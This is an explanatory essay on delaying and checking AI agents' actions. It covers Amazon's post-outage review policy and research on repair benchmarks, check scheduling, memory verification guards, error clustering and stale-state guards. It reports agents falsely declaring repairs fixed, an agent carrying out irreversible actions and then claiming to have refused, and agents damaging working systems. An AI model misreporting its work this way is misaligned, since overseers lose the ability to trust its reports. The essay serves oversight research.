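The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if no AI wrote the code. The document also covered incidents since the previous summer, whereas Amazon's reply covers one week. The published evidence doesn't show how many of the earlier incidents involved AI. Either way, a staged release is meant to limit how far an error can spread, so Amazon's own explanation points to a weakness in containment. The incidents were in the retail business, not AWS, so they are weak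 evidence about the bake times Liguori describes.

### Ninety days of "controlled friction"

Amazon responded with a temporary policy for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the policy was meant to add "controlled friction" while the company worked on more lasting safeguards. Before releasing a change, engineers had to get two people to review it and, as NDTV also reported, document it.

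Reports conflict on whether Amazon added a separate rule for AI-assisted changes. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and said in its own statement that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial could be consistent with the 90-day policy if the two-reviewer rule applied to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

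A rule of that kind would be a tiered hold, with the tier set by the system affected. An engineer couldn't avoid it by not mentioning that an AI tool had helped, as they could with a rule for AI-assisted changes. It would also cover mistakes that people make without AI. However, it would delay harmless changes to those systems too.

A second reviewer is a less reliable safeguard than a bake time. If each reviewer independently caught half of the bad changes, two would catch three-quarters. But reviewers who rely on the same outdated wiki are likely to accept the same bad advice, and they may tire of reviewing, as users of coding agents tire of approval prompts. The change must also wait until a colleague is free, which resembles the idle days that Amazon had worked to remove. A staged release tests the change on real requests, so it can expose an error that every reviewer would have missed.

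If the 90 days began with the March 10 meeting, they ended around June 8. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon then dropped, extended or replaced the policy, or of how many outages it prevented. A fall in outages would not by itself show that the policy worked, because four serious incidents in one week is unusual and a quieter period would probably have followed anyway. A better test would compare the 335 systems with similar ones outside the policy, and count how many days the extra review added to each change.

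Amazon's later statements about engineering don't fill the gap. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an October memo that tells engineers to judge their work by long-term outcomes, not by how much AI they use, and acknowledges that such outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to measure. In *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, Bishop (2026) reported that an AWS team took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. A typical AWS change takes about that long to reach every region, but the release doesn't show that AWS has shortened its bake times, because publishing a model for others to download is different from changing a service that customers already depend on.

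### Agents that stop before a system has recovered

An agent that repairs a broken service has to decide how long to watch it before calling the job finished. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this. They built 20 tasks from three business applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat service, each running with simulated customers. They introduced faults, such as a database that accepted too few connections, and gave the agent an hour to diagnose and repair the problem.

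When the agent said it was finished, the researchers stopped it from making further changes and kept the simulated customers active for three minutes. To pass, the service had to respond quickly and with few errors. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault, without damaging data or changing anything off limits. The 10 models passed 38% of 3,000 attempts. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59%.

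In 55% of the attempts with usable records, the agent carried out every step of the known solution, but 41% of those attempts still failed. About half of these failures occurred only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes the repair needed more time, for example to clear a queue of unfinished jobs. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that somebody had to clean up before the service could recover. Most of these services did not return to normal during the three-minute check.

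This might suggest that agents should simply wait longer, but the ones that did wait longer passed less often.

| Time between the full repair and declaring success | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

Harder tasks taking longer doesn't fully explain the difference, because it also appeared when Fu and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes passed more often than those that took at least five minutes, by 20 percentage points on average.

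The researchers didn't assign the waiting times, so this doesn't prove that waiting is harmful. An agent that notices something wrong has a reason to wait longer, so a long wait may mean the attempt was already in trouble. Agents also used the time to make further changes, some of which broke a working repair. Agents that left the system alone after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% of the time for those that kept changing it. In 329 attempts, the agent applied the full repair but failed a safety check, most often (in 145 attempts) because it had moved scheduled maintenance to a time that was still unsafe.

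Looking at the system more often didn't clearly help either. Agents that made nine or more checks without changing anything passed 52% of the time, while those that made fewer than five passed 63%. More reasoning also made little difference. Moving eight of the models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate from 39% to 44%, which could be chance, and more than doubled the cost.

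Waiting exposes an error only if something happens during the wait to trigger it. In 782 of the failed attempts, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. An agent could watch such a service for the whole hour without learning that its repair would vanish at the next restart, while restarting the service would show this within minutes.

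A single successful test can also mislead. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, making a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem, each time after a test passed in the brief interval before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, the agent succeeded and correctly reported it in all 17 attempts. Repeated requests would have exposed the returning fault, and for the same reason AWS waits for many requests before it continues a release.

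An operator could therefore accept an agent's claim that a repair is finished only after the service has restarted and then handled a set number of requests normally. This need not take long, since the benchmark's check lasted only three minutes. That is less than the 3.7 minutes that agents that made the full repair but still failed typically spent between their last correct action and declaring success.

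## Experiments with agents that decide when to stop for a check

The agents in the repair benchmark decided when to stop watching a service, and many declared success before it had recovered. Several research groups have used a separate rule to make that kind of decision, by weighing the burden of one more check against the risk of continuing without it. Their experiments come closest to testing adaptive holds on AI agents, though most count the number of checks instead of the hours of waiting.

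### Where to put checks in a long task

An agent that books a trip may take 30 steps, and a mistake in the third can spoil the rest. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. The most common error was an action that didn't match the agent's description of it. In one case, the log listed July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9.

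People dealt with errors in a regular cycle:

1. Confirm: they compared the latest result with what they had asked for.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, they went back and looked through the steps one at a time until they found the first bad one.
3. Correct: they told the agent what to fix.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end, as most agents require. Checking every step was no better, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself."

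Zhou and colleagues turned the cycle into a formula for placing checks between these extremes. Suppose that the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time still to come for checking and redoing is

V(i) = min over j of { C + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ q(m)·[D(m − i) + R(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)] }

where the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time it takes to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step;
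- P(i, j) is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right;
- q(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one.

The user spends C on the check regardless of the result. If the check finds no wrong step, they continue from step j. If step m was the first wrong step, they inspect m − i steps to find it, wait while the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and continue from step m − 1. The calculation starts at the last step, where V is zero, and works backward. It leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, which is the same wherever the checks are placed.

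The table applies the formula to 12 image edits, using values from the paper's simulations. Each edit has a 91% chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. Running the steps for the first time adds 120 seconds under every schedule.

| When the user checks | Expected time for checking and redoing |
|---|---|
| After every step | 147 seconds |
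| After steps 4, 8 and 12 | 78 seconds |
| Only at the end | 116 seconds |

The best schedule here is a check every four steps. The formula gives evenly spaced checks when all the steps are alike.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university to supervise a simulated agent on three tasks. Each person did every task twice, once with the formula's checks and once with a single check at the end. The simulated agent made a mistake at the same point both times.

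| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by checking partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Playing Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

The average time fell 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Almost all of the benefit came from early mistakes. Checking partway cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, since little work then needed redoing. Each check also took 38% less time, because the user had fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred checking partway and seven preferred checking at the end. Most disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

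The reported time saving is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the comparison used only runs that contained an error. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down. More accurate agents would reduce the saving further. In the paper's simulations, an agent that gets 70% of steps right needs a check after nearly every step, while one that gets 99% right needs only the check at the end.

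The experiment is good evidence for checking partway through a task, but the researchers didn't compare adaptive checks with checks at fixed intervals. They used a single accuracy and a single set of times for each task and chose not to adjust them for individual users, so the schedule didn't respond to what the agent was doing.

The simulations come closer. In one, an agent doing a 16-step task gets steps 1 to 5 right 90% of the time, steps 6 to 9 only 75% of the time and the rest 95% of the time. By the formula, the best schedule puts more checks in the weak stretch, with checks after steps 4, 7, 9 and 16. The expected time for checking and redoing is then about 125 seconds, compared with about 134 seconds for four evenly spaced checks. Fitting the checks to the task saves about 9 seconds, while adding two checks to the final one in the image example saved 38 seconds.

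Another simulation, with checks placed at random and 5,000 runs at each of many frequencies, gives a similar impression. The formula's schedule was only slightly faster than random checks at the best frequency. Having about the right number of checks seems to matter more than exactly where they are placed, at least when the user can undo any mistake by having the agent repeat some steps.

That condition rules out most of the actions that need a hold. The formula counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to it, and making checks compulsory before high-stakes actions.

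They also propose a way to adjust the timing of checks during a task, though they didn't test it on people. The system counts successes and failures for each kind of step. If it starts with nine successes and one failure, it estimates accuracy at 90%. One more failure lowers the estimate to 9 out of 11, or 82%, so the next check comes sooner.

### When another check is worth its price

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMV-GUARD, a program designed for actions that an agent can't take back. It deals with agents that remember facts between sessions, such as a customer's address, and may act on them after they have gone out of date. The program sits between the agent and its tools, so the agent's action waits until the program allows it. This position matters because *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 models, found that some agents carried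 out an irreversible action and only afterward claimed to have refused.

For each action that would change something, AMV-GUARD goes through these steps:

1. It lists the remembered facts that the action depends on.
2. It estimates the chance that each one is wrong, from its age, its source and any conflicting records.
3. For every available check, it compares the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of deciding after the check, including the check's price.
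4. It runs the check with the largest net benefit, updates its estimates and repeats the comparison.
5. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a pair of checks that would be.
6. When nothing more is worth checking, it lets the action through if the expected loss and the chance of serious harm are within set limits. Otherwise it declines.

If a check raises the probability that a necessary fact is wrong to at least 95%, the program returns the action to the agent, which can propose a different one.

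The paper's example is a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the address has a 20% chance of being out of date. Declining to ship costs $10 in delay and annoyance. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, ignoring the separate limits on risk.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship now | Check, then decide | Decline |
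|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | $3 | $10 |
| $200 | $40 | $7.60 | $10 |
| $500 | $100 | $11 | $10 |

The agent should ship a $10 set of documents without checking, but it should check the address before shipping a $200 item. If the check supports the address, the chance of an error falls from 20% to 2.7%, and the expected loss from shipping is about $5. If the check contradicts the address, the chance of an error rises to 69%, and the agent should decline to ship.

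For a $500 item, the $1 check isn't worth buying because the agent would decline to ship whatever the result. Even after a favorable result, the expected loss from shipping would be about $14. With these numbers, a check is worthwhile when the possible loss is between $20 and $320.

With a second independent check, two favorable results would lower the chance of an error to 0.3%. The expected cost of a policy that uses both checks is about $6.20, less than the expected cost of declining. A rule that evaluates checks one at a time would miss this option, so AMV-GUARD also considers pairs. On the researchers' development data, considering pairs raised the share of safe actions that it let through from 17% to 100%, without letting through any harmful ones.

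The table is based on the value of information, the principle that a check helps only when its result could change what the agent does. On average, the check doesn't make a given action any safer, because the good news and the bad news balance out. Likewise, holding an action for another hour helps only if something might surface that would lead somebody to cancel it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to interrupting users with questions. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, its rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

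### Results against always checking and never checking

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-GUARD in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. They took 640 test cases, altered some of the facts the agent remembered, and ran each case three times. The table includes a version of AMV-GUARD that chooses its checks in advance and doesn't reconsider after seeing a result. The cost column uses the benchmark's own units, in which an ordinary check counts as 1.

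| Rule | Cases where a harmful action went through | Cases where the agent acted | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 62.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 38.8% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-GUARD | 0% | 44.2% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

AMV-GUARD spent 38% less than the always-check rule, completed nearly as many tasks, and let no harmful actions through. But most of the improvement in safety comes from its ability to decline actions. The always-check rule went ahead after its checks without weighing the remaining risk, even though some of the checks were unreliable. The version with checks chosen in advance did weigh that risk, and it also let no harmful actions through. Adapting after each result therefore helped only by cutting checking costs by 34%, as the last two rows show, and by allowing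 a few more tasks to be completed.

The saving held for two other models, at 42% and 59%. With one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adapting also lowered the share of completed tasks from 75% to 70%.

The 0% figure covers only the remembered facts that the program is meant to check. When the researchers also counted plans that were wrong from the start, about 7% of runs with AMV-GUARD caused harm. The test cases were unusually dangerous, since two-thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful. An agent whose memories are mostly right would benefit less from any of these checks.

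The result was weaker in AppWorld, a second simulated environment, where the researchers used only the core of the program.

| Rule | Cases where a harmful action went through | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Always check | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| AMV-GUARD | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Always checking was the safest rule here, but it left almost nine tasks in ten unfinished. AMV-GUARD did 21% less checking than the version that chose its checks in advance. The small differences between the two in the table could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks.

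A rule of this kind also depends heavily on the losses someone enters into it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the remembered facts the same and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-GUARD ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases. None of the high-loss cases ended in a harmful action, but 64% of the medium-loss cases did, because under the rule the loss was too small to justify a check. If an operator set the losses too low, the rule would skip checks on actions that matter in the same way.

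The program also can't check a fact it hasn't listed. Harmful actions went through in 8% of cases when the tools were of a kind it hadn't seen in training, and in 15% when the subject matter was unfamiliar.

Adapting the amount of checking to new evidence sometimes brings no benefit. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) considers an agent whose tools may have become unreliable without anyone knowing. It proves that finding out whether they have has no value if the same amount of checking is best either way. In its simulations, the gain from adjusting checking to the latest evidence ranged from none to modest for the same spending.

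### Errors that come in clusters

An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead it to a second wrong conclusion. If errors cluster like this, a recent mistake is a reason to hold the agent's next actions for longer. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe such clusters with a Hawkes process, a kind of model that insurers also use for cyberattacks. In its simplest form, the error rate at time t is

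λ(t) = μ + a·Σ e^(−β(t − s))

where the sum runs over all past errors, and s is the time of each one. The agent makes errors at a background rate μ. Every error raises the rate by a, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. The full model has two kinds of error, wrong actions and wrong beliefs about the project, and each kind can lead to the other.

Suppose that an agent normally makes one error every 10 hours, so μ is 0.1 an hour, and that each error raises the error rate by 0.6 an hour, an increase that fades with β = 1. The rate is seven times its usual level right after a mistake, about three times that level an hour later, and nearly back to normal after three hours. Each error leads directly to a/β = 0.6 further errors on average. Those lead to more, for a total of 1.5 extra errors for each original error. If closer checking halves the added rate, the total falls to about 0.4,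 so checking after a mistake prevents about one further error for each original error, in addition to catching errors that have already happened.

The basic rule calculates the best hold from the error rate. For the $10,000 transfer, with a usual error rate of 1%, the best hold is about 10 hours. If the chance of an error follows the same pattern, a transfer should wait about 18 hours if it is issued right after a mistake, about 15 if it is issued an hour after the mistake, and about 11 if it is issued three hours after.

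### Do earlier errors predict later ones?

Yan and colleagues looked for clusters of errors in AgentLogs, a collection of recorded sessions by GitHub's coding agents. They found 161 errors in 163 sessions from five software projects. About five minutes into one session, the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the correct location. Three minutes later, it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing.

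They fitted two models to the earlier sessions and tested them on 78 later ones. Both models used the project, the type of AI model and the age of the session, and one also used the agent's earlier errors. The model that included earlier errors predicted the timing of errors better by 10.0 nats, a logarithmic measure of fit, which means the recorded timing was about 23,000 times as likely under that model as under the other. Spread over the 52 errors in the test sessions, this is an increase in likelihood of about 21% per error, which is useful but far from a reliable warning.

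The evidence is thin. Of the 78 test sessions, 49 had no errors and 21 had one, so all the evidence about repeated errors comes from the other eight. The 90% interval for the gain runs from 3.0 to 17.6 nats. The researchers couldn't distinguish the gain from zero on a smaller test set they had used earlier, and history didn't help in one of the five projects. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

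A second, larger set of records comes from ODCV-Bench, which gives agents tasks whose goals conflict with their constraints. In 950 runs, agents made 270 technical mistakes, such as calling a tool without the information it needs. A sixth of the runs contained at least one mistake, and a third of those contained another. Past mistakes again improved the predictions after adjusting for the model and the task.

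Errors can cluster even if one doesn't cause the next, because some tasks are harder than others. Under either explanation, another error is more likely after a mistake, which justifies a longer hold. The explanation does affect when the hold can be shortened again. If the mistake leads to more errors by leaving false information in the agent's working notes, the risk should fade once those notes are corrected. If the task is hard, the hold should stay long until the task is over.

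Other studies suggest that mistakes do cause some of the later ones:

- *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved an agent repeating or building on its earlier mistakes.
- *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

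The effect may be weaker in current agents. Yan and colleagues note that when researchers inserted mistakes into models' earlier work, later accuracy fell, except in models that reasoned before answering.

Many errors also need no intervention. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that in runs with more than one error, agents recovered unaided from 57% of the later errors, and from 76% of those that were the same type as an earlier one. A hold that lengthened after every error would therefore delay many agents that were about to correct themselves. But partial recovery helped little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none. An error that the agent hasn't fixed is therefore a better trigger for a longer hold than an error alone. Claude Code's auto mode uses roughly this kind of trigger when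 it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row.

### Handing control back and forth

Yan and colleagues also used their model to decide when a person should take over. Their controller manages a simulated project in which either a person or an AI system is in charge. It tracks the project's progress and when errors occur, and sets how urgently control should switch between the two. It also sets how much checking to do while the person is in charge. Human work costs more than AI work, each handover has a fee, and errors damage the project.

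The scores have no natural unit, but the researchers calculated the score a controller could achieve if it always knew the true error rate. When the AI system started in charge, the trained controller closed 93% of the gap between leaving the AI system alone and this ideal. When the person started in charge, it closed 75% of the gap between keeping the person in charge throughout and the ideal.

A version without the record of when errors occurred did worse in both cases. When the person started in charge, it did worse than never handing over control. An adaptive rule can therefore do worse than a fixed one if it responds to the wrong information.

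In runs that began with the AI system in charge, the controller put the person in charge 76% of the time when the price of human time was 25% below its starting value, and 14% of the time when it was 25% above. There were 23% more errors at the higher price.

The simulation behind these results favors the controller by assuming that checking weakens the clusters and that the controller learns of each error as soon as it happens. Errors in the $10,000 transfers take four hours on average to surface, and by then the added risk in the example above would have almost disappeared. A hold that lengthened only after somebody noticed a mistake would miss most of the dangerous period. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection could make steady supervision more valuable than reacting to errors. They also say that a critical incident needs an immediate override, which their gradual handovers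 don't provide.

A simpler response to trouble, holding back risky commands, has done well in tests with real models. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measured how often an agent damages correct work while trying to fix a mistake that a user wrongly accused it of making. Without protection, the rate was 42%. One gate withheld destructive commands until the agent pointed to evidence in its files or the user confirmed a second time, which cut the rate to 12%. Another blocked the next irreversible command after a detected failure, which cut the rate to 11%. Agents still accepted many of the false accusations, but they damaged work less often as a result.

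### How often a cautious rule stops safe actions

Delaying an agent's action allows time to find errors, but circumstances may also change during the delay. For example, an agent may decide to release a dataset because it has passed a quality test. While the command waits, another program may record that the data has failed a new test, or it may only update an audit number. Either update changes the record, but only the failed test makes the release unsafe.

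In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared three guards that check for changes at the moment an action takes effect. They built 16 kinds of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, and had another program change the data just before the agent's command ran.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, out of all trials |
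|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record itself has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition that the action needs no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a guard, 45.5% of actions in this test were unsafe. All three guards stopped every unsafe action, so the two more cautious ones were no safer than the third, and they also stopped most of the safe work.

The 80% figure comes from the test's design, in which exactly four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record. In practice, the number of false alarms depends on how often the data changes. In a further test, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents worked. The guard that looks for any change to the record needlessly blocked 5% of the agents' attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 46% when 70% were.

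Longer holds make this worse. If harmless changes reach a record once a day on average, the chance that an action runs into one is 4% if it waits one hour and 34% if it waits 10 hours. A system with long holds should therefore test the conditions themselves before release. AWS does something similar when it checks for active alarms before each stage of a release.

The guard that tests conditions depends on somebody listing them. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their lists didn't cover, such as an expired approval. This guard missed all five, while the two cautious ones caught three. A change to the record could instead lead to another check, so that harmless changes would cause only a short delay and unlisted dangers would still get some attention.

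The guards also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. When the agent reported which version of the record it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models gave the wrong version number. When the system tracked the version itself, no decisions led to unsafe changes. The models' confidence was about as good as chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones, and they put 87% of their proposals in the highest confidence band. Most of the models were small ones that run on local hardware, but two larger ones did no better.

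A blocked agent may try again. The agent repeated the unsafe action 48% of the time when the rejection message said only that the version had changed and the agent got a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.
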